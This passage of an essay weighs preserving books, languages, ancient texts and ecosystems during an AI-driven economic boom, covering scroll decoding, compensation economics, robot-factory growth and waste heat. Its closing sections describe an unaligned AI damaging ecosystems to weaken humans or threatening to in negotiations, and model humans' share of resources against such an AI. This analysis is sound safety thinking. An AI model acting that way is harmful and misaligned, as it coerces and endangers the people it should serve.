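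A compromise would be to save the pages now and open them later, since an article is much harder to recover if nobody saved it before its website closed. British law already lets major libraries collect websites, though readers can mostly see the copies only on library premises. A closed archive would be little use to reporters who need old articles today, but it would keep the record for people who have centuries to decide what they value.

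### Books cut up for scanning

AI companies can also destroy copies of books while preserving their text. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), the AI company Anthropic bought millions of printed books, many of them used. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026) quoted a *Washington Post* article about an internal document that described the aim as scanning "all the books in the world".

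The judge ruled that this scanning was fair use, which copyright law permits without the author's consent. The judge reasoned that the company had replaced each paper copy with a more convenient digital one, without adding copies or giving them to anyone else. That reasoning is sensible in a copyright case, but it also means that the public got no copy to replace the paper one. If a scan became the last copy of a book, later readers would depend on a private company having kept it and being willing to share it.

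For most of these books the loss is probably negligible, because destroying one used copy of a bestseller leaves thousands of others. There is no sign in the court record that the company destroyed rare books. But nobody seems to have checked how many copies of each title remained elsewhere, and a local history with a print run of 200 may have few copies left.

A physical copy of a book can also hold things that the text doesn't. The mathematician Pierre de Fermat wrote his most famous claim in the margin of his copy of Diophantus's *Arithmetica*. That copy is lost, but the note survives because Fermat's son printed it in a new edition in 1670. A scan would also have captured the note, but it would miss anything a camera of the time couldn't detect. For example, bookbinders used to reinforce bindings with strips cut from older manuscripts, and scholars still find unknown texts on these strips.

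Rare books are therefore the ones to worry about. Fortune (2026) reported that De Vries, a dealer in old and rare books, had received an emailed bulk order that gave no purpose. The email does not show that the buyer meant to scan the books, or even that the order was genuine. But a company that wants unusual text has a reason to seek out unusual books, and it can scan them without cutting them up. Libraries have scanned books this way for years, using cradles and overhead cameras, though this is slower and costs more.

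### Reviving a language from documents

Wampanoag, a language of coastal Massachusetts, had not been spoken for more than a century when Jessie Little Doe Baird, a member of the Mashpee Wampanoag tribe, began working to revive it in 1993. She had many documents in the language to work from, including a complete Bible printed by a missionary and several Native translators in 1663, and letters, wills and land deeds left by Native people. Baird and other linguists worked out the grammar from these documents and used related living languages to help with pronunciation and missing words. Baird's daughter became the first person in generations to grow up speaking Wampanoag.

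The Erie people lived south of the lake named after them until Iroquois armies scattered them in the 1650s. Almost nothing of their language survives except a few names. A French missionary reported that it resembled Huron, so linguists think it belonged to the same family. They could use Huron and its relatives to invent a language that Erie speakers might have found familiar, but related languages differ in thousands of unpredictable ways, as Spanish and Portuguese do. Even a far more intelligent linguist with the same few names could not tell which of many possible reconstructions matched the language the Erie spoke.

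Aboriginal people in Tasmania have created a language called palawa kani from word lists that Europeans made in the 18th and 19th centuries. The island once had several languages, but none was recorded well enough to be revived on its own, so palawa kani combines them. Its speakers have a language of their own that contains their ancestors' words, although no ancestor spoke it in that form.

Hebrew, the best-known revived language, began from a much stronger position because Jews had kept praying, studying and writing in it through the centuries when it was no one's everyday language.

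### Reading the Herculaneum scrolls

AI has made it possible to read some records that scholars had nearly given up on. When Vesuvius erupted in AD 79, it buried a villa at Herculaneum and turned its library of papyrus scrolls into something like charcoal. Excavators found the scrolls in the 1750s. Over the next century, people ruined many of them by trying to open them by hand, and hundreds remain unopened.

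In 2023 the computer scientist Brent Seales and two technology investors launched the Vesuvius Challenge, a competition with prizes for reading the scrolls without opening them. The method has four steps:

1. Researchers scan a scroll with powerful X-rays from a particle accelerator, which gives a three-dimensional image with details smaller than a hundredth of a millimeter.
2. Software and human helpers trace the rolled-up sheet through the image and flatten it into a page.
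3. A neural network looks for ink. The ink contains carbon, as the burnt papyrus does, so it hardly shows up in X-rays, but it leaves a faint texture. The network learns this texture from places where people have already identified ink.
4. Specialists in ancient papyri read the letters that appear.

The network's input patches are too small to hold a whole letter, so it can't complete a Greek word just because the word is common. The main prize required four passages of at least 140 characters, each with at least 85% of its characters legible to specialists. In February 2024 the organizers awarded it to Youssef Nader, Luke Farritor and Julian Schilliger, who had recovered over 2,000 characters, or about 5% of one scroll. The text is a work of philosophy, probably by Philodemus, about whether scarce things give more pleasure than plentiful ones. In 2025 researchers read the title of another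 sealed scroll, Philodemus's *On Vices*.

This is encouraging for people who want to accumulate wealth first. The scrolls were unreadable for almost 2,000 years, until better tools made it possible to start reading them. But this worked only because earlier owners had kept hundreds of lumps that seemed worthless, and no scanner can recover the scrolls that impatient readers scraped apart. Archaeologists have never excavated the whole villa, and some hope that it holds more scrolls. A mine or a data center built on a buried site like this could destroy its records before anyone knew they were there.

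### Filling gaps in inscriptions

AI can also suggest what a damaged text used to say, even where no trace of the missing letters survives. Yannis Assael, Thea Sommerschield and colleagues (2022) trained a system called Ithaca on about 78,000 ancient Greek inscriptions. To test it, they hid up to ten characters at a time in inscriptions whose text they knew. Ithaca's first suggestion was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for historians working alone and 72% for historians using Ithaca.

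In 2025 the same researchers and others published Aeneas, a similar system for Latin. For gaps of up to ten characters, its top twenty suggestions included the right answer 73% of the time, or 58% when the length of the gap was unknown. This is an easier standard than Ithaca's, since a historian still has to choose among the twenty.

These results are impressive for short gaps, but errors accumulate when an inscription has many. If it has ten gaps and each restoration independently has a 72% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 4%. The systems also do best with wording that is common in their training data, such as the set phrases that open decrees. Unusual names and unexpected events are much harder to predict, and they are often what historians most want to know.

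Better models will raise these figures, but they cannot recover information that the surviving evidence doesn't contain. Suppose a name is missing from a stone inscription and 50 names fit the gap equally well. If no other evidence favors one of them, the best possible system will be right 2% of the time. Better instruments can help by finding traces that nobody could detect before, such as scratches below the worn surface. They cannot help if the stone has been ground into gravel, or if a song was never written down and everyone who knew it has died.

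### Keeping a practice alive

Even a complete record of a practice is not the same as having people who still do it. A library may hold every word of a language that nobody uses to argue, joke or comfort a child. By the 1970s, no Hawaiian navigator still knew how to cross the open ocean without instruments, although scholars had written about the old voyages. In 1976 Mau Piailug, a navigator from the Micronesian island of Satawal, guided the canoe *Hōkūleʻa* from Hawaii to Tahiti using the stars and the ocean swell. He later taught Nainoa Thompson, a Hawaiian who had also been studying the stars in a planetarium. Thompson made the voyage himself in 1980. Records helped him, but he also needed a teacher who had learned to feel the swell as a child.

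An advanced AI might one day take over part of that role. Trained on thousands of hours of conversation, it could preserve a speaker's rhythm, humor and choice of words far better than a grammar book, and a community could learn from it a century after its last fluent speaker died. This would make languages much easier to recover if somebody made the recordings in time. But if a company held the recordings and the speakers' grandchildren had no access to them, the language would be preserved without the community being able to relearn it.

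People whose ancestors spoke a lost language might not want to revive it. Children who grow up speaking English in a city may be curious about their great-grandparents' songs without wanting to use the language in daily life, and having an archive can't make them want to. Those who do learn it will change it, because they will need words for things their ancestors never saw.

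## Whether savings can keep pace with the value of what is lost

People who cannot restore a forest or a language might still make up for its loss by setting money aside and spending the proceeds on other things they value. (This assumes for now that some payment could be enough, which some philosophers deny for certain losses.) The savings grow as they earn a return, but the amount needed may grow too, because people tend to value scarce things more as they get richer. If that amount grows faster than the savings, a fund that looks generous at first will eventually run out.

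### Krutilla's argument about wilderness

Economists once worried mainly about running out of materials. Stanley Jevons warned in 1865 that the rising cost of coal would undermine the British economy, but oil soon replaced coal for many purposes. *Economics of Natural Resource Scarcity* (Krautkraemer 2005) describes a study of the United States between 1870 and 1958, when the population quadrupled and yearly output grew twentyfold. Natural resources still became less scarce, except for forests.

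John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, argued in *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967) that technology was far better at finding substitutes for coal or copper than for a canyon. As technology improves, an hour's work buys more manufactured goods, but it can't produce another canyon. The relative price of wilderness, meaning how much ordinary consumption people would give up for a little more of it, should therefore rise over time. *Accounting for the increasing benefits from scarce ecosystems* (Drupp, Hänsel and colleagues, 2024) compares national parks with television. Richer people want more of both, and companies respond by making more shows, but the natural supply of parks doesn't grow to meet demand.

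Krutilla thought it improbable that "the grand geomorphologic wonders could be replicated or extinct species resurrected" (quoted in Smith, *Relative Prices, Technical Change, and Environmental Preservation*, 1975). Colossal's edited wolves do not yet amount to a resurrected species. Krutilla also pointed out that people may value a unique landscape simply because it exists (Resources, *Conservation Reconsidered Turns 50*, 2017), so flooding a canyon can be a loss even to someone who never meant to visit it.

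Better technology doesn't necessarily raise the relative price of wild places. The price might stay flat if people lost interest in them as they got richer, or were equally happy with artificial ones. Smith worked out that the rise depends on how strongly demand for wild places grows with income, how close the available substitutes are, and how easily an economy can turn its resources into more of the scarce good, which is hardly possible for a canyon or a species.

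Scarcity also makes each further loss more serious. The ecologist Aldo Leopold, whom Krutilla admired, imagined a neighborhood with six vacant lots where children play ball. *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (Banzhaf, 2016) quotes his view that building on the first five might count as development, but building on the sixth would be stupidity. In a shorter article, Krutilla (1967) explained how a government could still make this mistake. If it decides about one place at a time and always follows the majority, the minority who value wild rivers lose every vote until none remain. A company clearing land during an AI boom could do the same by judging each site as if the others would still be there.

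### The Hells Canyon dam

In the 1960s, power companies wanted to build a dam on the Snake River in Hells Canyon, the deepest gorge in North America, between Idaho and Oregon. *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) used the proposal to test Krutilla's argument with numbers.

A conventional analysis put the dam's benefits at $2.9 million a year, the amount it would save compared with the next cheapest source of the same electricity. Fisher and colleagues objected that this saving would shrink, because new power plants would keep getting cheaper to run while the dam's technology stayed the same. Allowing for this lowered the dam's total benefits by only 5% to 11%. But because the dam was only slightly cheaper than the alternatives, its net value fell by about half, to $13.8 million in the central case.

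They could not put a price on everything the canyon offered, such as rare material for scientific research, so they asked how much an undammed canyon would have to be worth in its first year for its total value to match the dam's. Their central case discounted future benefits at 9% a year. It assumed that the value of a visit would rise by 5% a year and that the number of visits people wanted to make would at first grow by 10% a year. After 20 years the canyon would have as many visitors as it could hold without crowding, which limited further growth.

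On these assumptions, the canyon had to be worth only $80,122 in the first year to justify preserving it. Even the least favorable combination of discount rate and growth that Fisher and colleagues considered required only $147,422. They estimated the canyon's actual value at $895,000 ($420,000 for fishing and $475,000 for hunting), about eleven times the $80,122 needed. This was still less than a third of the dam's $2.9 million, so an analyst who compared only the two yearly figures would have recommended the dam.

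The result depends on growth in the canyon's benefits. If they had stayed constant, they would have had to be about $1.24 million a year to match the dam at a 9% discount rate, so $895,000 would not have been enough. The assumed growth in visitor numbers is open to doubt, since few activities grow by 10% a year for two decades, but the canyon's benefits could match the dam's without it. If the number of visits had never changed and only the value of each visit had risen by 5% a year, a first-year value of about $550,000 would have been enough. Krutilla's price effect alone was therefore enough to reverse the decision.

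Fisher and colleagues also proved, more generally, that if people can't undo a development but would soon want to, it can be right to leave the land alone even when developing it would be worthwhile today. In 1975 Congress ruled out the Hells Canyon dam by making the canyon a national recreation area.

### How fast the price rises

Later economists turned Krutilla's argument into a formula. Hoel and Sterner (2006), in *Discounting and Relative Prices*, considered people who care about two things: ordinary consumption, C, and the quality of their environment, E. How well off people are is

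U = [a × C^((s−1)/s) + (1 − a) × E^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1)),

where a is the weight that people give to consumption. The number s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people accept more of one good in place of the other. If people could buy environmental quality in a shop and its price rose by 1%, they would buy about s% less of it relative to other goods. When s is below 1, the two goods are poor substitutes.

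The relative price of the environment is the extra consumption that would just make up for losing one small unit of it. Dividing the benefit of a little more E by the benefit of a little more C gives

relative price = ((1 − a)/a) × (C/E)^(1/s).

If consumption grows at rate g and the environment at rate h, the ratio C/E grows at g − h, and the relative price grows at

p = (g − h)/s.

Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year while the area of forest stays the same. The price of forest then rises by 1% a year if s is 2, and by 4% if s is 0.5. If the forest also shrinks by 1% a year, these figures become 1.5% and 6%.

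### The fund that would make up for a loss

Suppose a company clears a forest that gives people benefits worth v a year at the start. To make up for the loss, a fund has to pay them v a year at first and increase the payments at rate p. If the fund earns a return r, the payment due in year t requires setting aside v × e^((p−r)t) today. Adding up all the payments for ever gives

fund = v/(r − p),

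provided p is less than r. If p equals or exceeds r, the later payments cost at least as much to fund as the earlier ones, so the total has no limit. Over a fixed number of years, T, the fund needed is v × (e^((p−r)T) − 1)/(p − r), or simply v × T when p and r are equal.

In an AI boom, both rates might be very high. Suppose consumption grows by 30% a year, savings earn 40% a year, and the amount of surviving forest stays the same. These are continuous rates, so consumption grows about 400-fold in 20 years. The table gives the fund needed as a multiple of v.

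| Elasticity of substitution, s | Yearly growth in the price | Fund needed if the boom lasts for ever | Fund needed for 20 years of boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 30% | 10 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 40% | No finite fund | 20 |
| 0.5 | 60% | No finite fund | 268 |

If people today value the forest at $1 million a year and s is 2, a fund of $4 million makes up for its loss permanently. A company that gained $10 million by clearing the forest could pay for that fund and keep $6 million. If s is 0.5 and everything else is the same, the company would need $268 million for the first 20 years alone, so clearing the forest would be a serious mistake.

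The speed of the boom matters less than one might expect, because a boom also raises the return on savings. In a standard formula that Hoel and Sterner start from, the return is r = ρ + α × g, where ρ measures people's impatience and α measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and α is 1.3, growth of 30% a year goes with a return of 40%, and the fund can keep up as long as s is above 0.75. With growth of 2% a year, the return would be 3.6%, and s would have to be above 0.56. Growth that is 15 times faster therefore makes the test only moderately harder to pass. (Hoel and Sterner add that the scarcity of the environment also affects the return, which this simple version ignores.)

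The boom must end at some point, since growth of 30% a year would multiply consumption by about ten trillion in a century. When s is low, the end of the boom does not rescue the fund, because the forest is still gone and people are still rich. Suppose that after 20 years growth drops to 2% a year and the return on savings to 5%. If s is 0.5, the price of forest is by then about 160,000 times its starting level and continues to rise by 4% a year. The fund needs 268 times v to cover the boom and another 5,460 times v to cover the years after it. If s is 2, the years after the boom add less than a fifth of v.

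The payment needed to make up for a loss can grow many times over and still be affordable if it starts small enough. If the forest's benefits are worth a millionth of total consumption at the start and s is 0.5, the yearly payment at the end of the boom is 0.04% of consumption, which a very rich society could easily afford. But if all the places the boom destroyed were worth 1% of consumption at the start, the payment would by then be about four times total consumption. So each company that clears a forest may be right that humanity could afford to make up for that loss, even if the combined losses from many such companies are more than humanity could ever pay for.

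### What surveys show about substitution

Economists can't observe s directly, because people can't buy forests or clean air the way they buy shoes. Instead, economists ask people in surveys how much they would pay for some environmental improvement, and compare the answers of richer and poorer groups. If people with 10% more income would pay 6% more, the income elasticity of their willingness to pay is 0.6. Under the formula for U above, s is 1 divided by this number, so a low s means that willingness to pay rises steeply with income.

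The largest set of estimates comes from Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2023), in *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay*. They searched more than 2,000 published articles and found 396 studies, covering 74 countries, with usable figures for both income and willingness to pay. Their central estimate of the income elasticity is 0.59, which gives an s of 1.70 (95% confidence interval 1.38 to 2.22). They also estimated that between 1993 and 2016 consumption per person grew by 1.82% a year while ecosystem services declined by 1.01% a year. Together these figures imply that the relative price of ecosystem services is rising by about 1.7% a year. In a study of Germany, Heckenhahn and Drupp found a rise of more than 4% a year in recent decades.

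An s of 1.70 supports the case for accumulating wealth first. In the boom described above, the price would then rise by about 18% a year, and a fund of 4.5 times v would last forever. The whole confidence interval is well above the threshold of 0.75.

But the average may be the wrong number to use, because a boom would make everyone far richer than the average person in these surveys. When Drupp and colleagues looked only at the quarter of their data with the highest incomes, the income elasticity was 1.91, which implies an s of about 0.52. With that figure, no finite fund could keep pace with an endless boom, and 20 years would take about 178 times v. The elasticity estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.85 to 3, so s could be between 0.34 and 1.2. The elasticity for the richer half of the data is only 0.71, hardly different from the 0.68 for the poorer half,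 so the higher figure might be due to peculiarities of the surveys in the top quarter. Still, those surveys are the closest available evidence about how very rich people value nature, and they suggest that savings would not keep pace.

The estimates also imply a different s for each kind of good, about 2.3 for water purification, 1.3 for biodiversity, and 1.15 for the spiritual and religious value of ecosystems. This pattern makes sense, since a treatment plant can do much of the water purification that a wetland does, but it cannot replace a sacred grove. But the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each figure. The surveys cover only ecosystems, so they give no estimate for languages, historical records or human lives.

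All these figures warrant caution. People answering a survey don't have to pay anything. The studies also covered very different things, and some of those that Drupp and colleagues counted under climate regulation were actually about renewable energy. Most of the studies concerned small local projects, and people may be more willing to give up one park out of many than to give up all of them. The elasticity also varied by continent. It was 0.28 in Asia and 0.82 in Europe.

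Surveys may also understate the compensation needed, because most ask what people would pay to improve their environment, not what they would accept for losing part of it. Someone might pay at most $50 to have a wood planted nearby but refuse $500 to let a developer cut down the one already there. *Losing the environment* (2016) cites evidence from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that the rate at which people exchange two goods can depend on which one they are giving up. A fund based on these surveys could therefore be too small from the start, even if s is high enough for it to keep pace afterwards.

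In a 2024 article in *Science*, Drupp, Hänsel and colleagues proposed that governments use an income elasticity of 1 by default, which they described as a balance between surveys, which had given about 0.4 to 0.8, and experts' judgments, which ran as high as 2. Most official guidance for judging public projects implicitly uses zero, as if richer people would pay no more for nature than poorer ones. The change would make a large difference even without an AI boom. With growth of 2% a year and a discount rate of 2%, a century of benefits from an ecosystem of constant size would be worth 131% more than under current practice, because the rise in their value exactly cancels the discounting.

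### Saving for an uncertain elasticity

*Valuation of natural capital under uncertain substitutability* (Gollier, 2018) shows that a planner who is unsure of s and uses a middling estimate will undervalue an ecosystem's future services. Suppose consumption will grow tenfold in a century. If the income elasticity is 1, the value of the services also grows tenfold. If the elasticity is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the value will either stay the same or grow a hundredfold, which averages to about fiftyfold. The average elasticity is 1 in both cases, but the uncertainty makes the expected value about five times as large.

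Suppose that in the AI boom s is equally likely to be 2 or 0.5, so the income elasticity is 0.5 or 2 respectively. A planner who used the average elasticity, 1.25, would set aside about 16 times v for 20 years of boom. The average of the funds needed in the two cases is 136 times v. Even that would leave people with about half of what they need if s turned out to be 0.5, and far too much if it were 2.

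Growth is also uncertain. If nature becomes most valuable in futures where people are already very rich, an extra dollar's worth of it does less good there, which is a reason to value it less now. Gollier took this into account and found that uncertainty about s still always raises the value of preserving nature. An AI system working for people who have not settled their values should therefore be more careful with forests than its best guess about s would suggest.

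### Weak and strong sustainability

Economists who study whether growth can last disagree about whether manufactured things can replace natural ones. Under weak sustainability, they largely can, so a society may run down its forests as long as it builds enough other wealth to compensate. Under strong sustainability, they cannot, so a society has to keep its natural wealth intact however rich it becomes. Drupp and colleagues note that many official measures of national wealth are based on weak sustainability, some implicitly. Defenders of the accumulation plan also assume weak sustainability when they promise that later wealth will make up for whatever humans lose on Earth.

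The formula for U includes both views as special cases. The table uses an invented case in which nature has a weight of 10%. It gives the extra consumption that would leave people as well off as before a loss, both today and after a boom has made them 400 times richer.

| Loss | When it happens | s = 2 | s = 1 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of nature | Today | 6.6% | 8% | 12.5% |
| Half of nature | After the boom | 0.3% | 8% | No amount is enough |
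| All of nature | Today | 23% | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| All of nature | After the boom | 1.1% | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

When s is 2, growth makes nature less important, and 1.1% more consumption would compensate a rich society for losing all of it. When s is 0.5, growth makes nature more important. People who are 400 times richer gain so little from consuming more that no amount of extra consumption could make up for losing even 2.3% of nature. When s is 1, half of nature is always worth 8% of consumption, but no amount of consumption could make up for losing the rest.

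The fund calculation is much less reliable for large losses than for small ones, because it prices each unit of nature as if the others were still there. This is close enough for a single forest but badly wrong for a boom that destroys half of all forests, since each one becomes more valuable as the others disappear. The bottom left of the table also shows why it is dangerous to apply survey results to losses on that scale. People may readily accept a shopping center in place of one local wood, which suggests a high s, but nobody could live without plants, however much else they consumed. So s probably falls as nature shrinks, and weak sustainability may be disastrously wrong for the last losses even if it is roughly right for the first.

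Some economists add to the formula a critical level of nature that people can't do without. Nature's decline then affects its relative price as if the rate of decline were multiplied by E/(E − M), where E is the present level of nature and M is the critical level. With E at 100 and M at 90, losing 1% of nature a year has the same effect as losing 10% a year would without a critical level. The price rises steeply as E approaches M, but until then people may see few signs of trouble, especially if nobody knows where M is.

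Treating nature as one good also hides losses within it. A country could plant enough pine trees to match the area of rainforest it clears, and E would look the same. *Bringing the economics of biodiversity into policy and decision-making* (2026) suggests setting separate targets for parts of biodiversity that can't replace one another. It notes that requiring developers to make up for damage nearby costs more than letting them do so anywhere in the country, and that part of the extra cost reflects real differences between places. An AI that minimized the cost of compensation would tend to choose the cheapest replacement, so its instructions would have to specify which replacements count.

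### Whose tastes set the price

All these calculations assume that people in the future will want roughly what people want now. Children who grow up with convincing artificial forests may be happy with them, which would raise s and make a small fund sufficient. But people might also come to want nature more. Fisher and colleagues thought that demand for wilderness was growing in the 1960s partly because people were becoming better educated. A boom that gave people centuries of leisure could also increase demand, by which time much of the wilderness would be gone.

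Gollier gives an example of how hard such tastes are to predict. In the late 17th century, French officials expanded the country's oak forests so that the navy would have timber to fight the British two centuries later. By the time the trees were ready, shipbuilders were using steel. The officials had misjudged s for oak in warships, but people now walk in the forests that remain and make wine barrels from the oak.

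## Whether sparing Earth would cost humans their share of influence

If savings can't make up for what a boom destroys, people might prefer to avoid the destruction. They could keep industry out of forests, refuse to mine in rare habitats, or limit the heat factories give off. But limits may slow whoever accepts them, and a rival that ignored them could pull ahead. How much influence humans would lose depends on how fast an automated economy can grow and how much of that growth requires using up Earth.

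### How fast robot factories could multiply

Today a company that builds a second factory also has to find a second workforce. In an industrial explosion, factories would make the robots that staff new factories, so industry could grow as fast as its machines could copy themselves. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect this to happen in three stages:

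1. AI systems direct human workers, using cameras and microphones to follow what they do. Individual workers become about twice as productive, better organization triples output, and office workers moving into manual jobs double it again. Together these changes raise physical output roughly tenfold.
2. Robots replace the human workers. No single robot has to copy itself, but a network of factories can make every machine in the network.
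3. Nanotechnology takes over, with tiny machines building a very wide range of things. Small machines should copy themselves faster than large ones, much as bacteria multiply faster than rats.

They measure speed by how long the stock of robots and other machines takes to double. They estimate the first doubling time, at the start of the second stage, in two ways. One starts from American manufacturing, which produces about 48 cents of value a year for every dollar of its buildings and equipment. If all that output were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that to between six months and a year.

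The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's pace, would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But making robots on that scale would require new factories, which are expensive to build quickly, and this raises the estimate to one to two years. Cheap AI engineering might halve it. Both methods therefore give about a year, though Davidson and Hadshar call the work a rough research note, and one passage in their appendix gives "a few years".

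*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reached a similar figure from US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. Binder treated robots and computer chips as products that the economy could make like any others, and found that a fully automated economy using 2017 methods could double its output about once a year. Allowing for construction time, the doubling time was still well under two years. This is useful support but not an independent check, because Binder had suggested one of Forethought's two methods.

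Growth could then speed up, because products usually get cheaper to make as companies make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before robots become twice as easy to make, at which point their number grows twice as fast. Suppose this takes three doublings and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three 18 months, and the next three nine months. After 12 doublings, less than six years from the start, there would be 4,096 times as many robots, and their number would be doubling every 23 days.

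One way to estimate how short doubling times could become is to look at animals. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so machines might eventually double in days or weeks too. One objection is that larger and more complex animals multiply more slowly, and an economy is far more complex than a rat. Carl Shulman replied in the 80,000 Hours interview that large animals grow slowly partly because food is hard to find, and that farm chickens with unlimited food become enormous in six weeks. Humans also spend years learning, whereas engineers can copy a trained AI immediately.

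### Reasons to expect slower growth

The automated economy has to start from the factories that exist now. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation took about four years to double and another two to double again.

Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Output of humanoids was doubling every six months, while output of arms was taking about eight years to double. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The world's output of certain precision gears would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. They assume that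 humans would run the factories and mostly set aside robots building robots, so their figures are a better guide to how an industrial explosion would start than to how fast it could become.

Mines may limit growth more than factories do. Developers often need more than a decade to explore a deposit and show that it is worth mining, and then several years to build the mine. A fast-growing economy could partly get around these delays by building many mines at once. If a mine takes three years to build and demand doubles every year, builders can start eight times as many mines as they currently need. They would still have to know where the ore is, and companies in such a hurry are unlikely to wait for biologists to survey each site.

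The forecast of doublings within days is the most speculative part. It requires costs to keep falling while the number of robots grows about a billionfold, and a single machine or material that improved more slowly could hold back everything else. An early doubling time of one to a few years has much better support. For Earth, the speed matters less than how many doublings occur. Ten doublings multiply an economy about a thousandfold, whether they take ten years or thirty.

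### How soon Earth would heat up

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. They now use about 1.8 × 10¹³ watts, which is roughly 0.04 watts for each square meter of Earth's surface. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, point out that this is negligible beside the 2.7 watts per square meter from the greenhouse gases people have added. About 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach Earth, so energy use would have to grow almost a hundredfold to equal 1% of it. The number of doublings needed is

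log₂(1.7 × 10¹⁵/1.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.6.

If energy use doubled every year, it would therefore reach 1% of incoming sunlight in less than seven years.

A warmer planet radiates more heat, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so it warms until it gives off as much as it receives. Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 kelvins, and it reflects about 30% of incoming sunlight. If industry adds heat equal to a fraction x of incoming sunlight, Balbi and Lingam's formula gives a warming of

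288 × [(1 + x/0.7)^(1/4) − 1].

For x = 1%, the warming is about 1.0°C. Heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs is a smaller amount and would warm it by 0.7°C. The table applies the formula to energy from sources such as nuclear power, which add heat Earth would not otherwise receive.

| Doublings of energy use | Share of incoming sunlight | Warming from the added heat |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.7% | 0.7°C |
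| 7 | 1.3% | 1.4°C |
| 8 | 2.7% | 2.7°C |
| 9 | 5.3% | 5.3°C |
| 10 | 10.6% | 10.4°C |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6°C could make biodiversity collapse worldwide. Warming would pass that level soon after the economy's ninth doubling, less than three doublings after the added heat reached 1% of sunlight.

They expect the formula to underestimate the warming because it ignores changes in the atmosphere, such as warmer air holding more water vapor, which traps more heat. But the oceans take decades to warm fully, so an economy that doubled every year could commit the planet to dangerous temperatures before anyone felt most of the effect.

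### Solar power and the space it needs

Solar panels add less heat than nuclear or fossil power because most of the sunlight they capture would have warmed the ground anyway. They add heat only to the extent that they are darker than the surface they cover. In Balbi and Lingam's idealized case, perfectly black and efficient panels add 30% as much heat for the same amount of energy.

Real panels waste most of the light they absorb, so the benefit depends on where people put them. Suppose desert sand reflects 35% of sunlight, while a panel reflects 10% and turns 25% into electricity. The panel then adds one unit of heat for each unit of electricity. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds three units of heat for each unit of electricity. Panels floating on the ocean would add very little heat, because seawater is already dark.

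But solar power takes up much more space. Sunlight at the surface averages about 185 watts per square meter over day and night, so panels with 25% efficiency produce about 46. Supplying electricity equal to 1% of incoming sunlight would take about 37 million square kilometers of panels, with no gaps between them. That is a quarter of Earth's land or a tenth of its ocean.

Farms and solar panels would compete with nature for land rather than sunlight, and farms would also compete for water and nutrients. Clamons estimates in *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* that wild plants, plankton, crops and solar panels together use only about 0.5% of the sunlight absorbed at Earth's surface. People can reduce the competition for land by putting panels on roofs, over parking lots, or above crops that grow well in partial shade, but these places would not be nearly enough for an economy that kept doubling.

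Much of the remaining space is at sea. Shulman noted in the 80,000 Hours interview that most of the open ocean has little life because nutrients sink out of the sunlit water, while coasts and places where deep water rises are full of life. Covering the emptier parts would probably destroy far less life than covering the same area of rainforest, but nobody knows what shading a tenth of the ocean would do to plankton, currents or rainfall.

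Industry also needs land for mines, factories and roads. Built-up land now covers around 1% of ice-free land. If that area grew in step with output, six doublings of output would bring it to about 64%. Taller buildings and better machines would slow the spread, but many habitats could disappear before waste heat became a serious problem. Moving industry into space would relieve both pressures, as long as people also used the energy there, because power beamed down to Earth would still end up as heat here.

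### Scruples and fragile ecosystems

Christiano recognized that people's scruples could weaken the strategy-stealing assumption. If people refuse to gain resources in certain ways, rivals without those scruples may pull ahead. In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated this problem from the difficulty of aligning AI, since even an AI that did exactly what people wanted would be at a disadvantage if their wishes ruled out the fastest ways to grow.

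Caring about Earth is a greater handicap in a race for influence than most long-term goals, at least while the fastest growth depends on clearing land. Someone who wants to fill galaxies with happy people can expand as fast as any rival and create those people after the race. But an ancient forest survives only if it is left standing the whole time.

Christiano also saw humans' dependence on ecosystems as a weakness. People need food, clean air and tolerable temperatures, while computers and robots could keep working after crops failed. An unaligned AI could damage ecosystems to weaken humans, or threaten to do so during negotiations. It might also damage ecosystems unintentionally through waste heat. If its energy use began at 1% of the world's total and doubled every year, its waste heat would equal 1% of incoming sunlight after about 13 years.

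This gives humans a strategic reason to protect at least the ecosystems that feed them and keep the climate stable. Indoor farms and sealed shelters would make people safer but weaken that reason. An AI whose only goal was to keep humans alive might choose the shelters and let the forests be destroyed.

Humans start with a large advantage, however. A majority with 99% of the world's resources doesn't have to copy everything that a small rival does. It can inspect the rival's factories, refuse to sell it parts, or shut it down, as Christiano and his coauthors noted in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge." Humans who are willing to use that power can hold back from some destructive growth and still keep their share of influence.

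### How slower growth changes humans' share

Suppose humans begin with 99 units of resources and an unaligned AI with one. The AI doubles its resources every year, and humans double theirs every D years. After t years, humans have

99 × 2^(t/D − t)

times as much as the AI. If D is 1, humans keep their 99%. The table shows what happens when humans grow more slowly and the AI accepts no limits.

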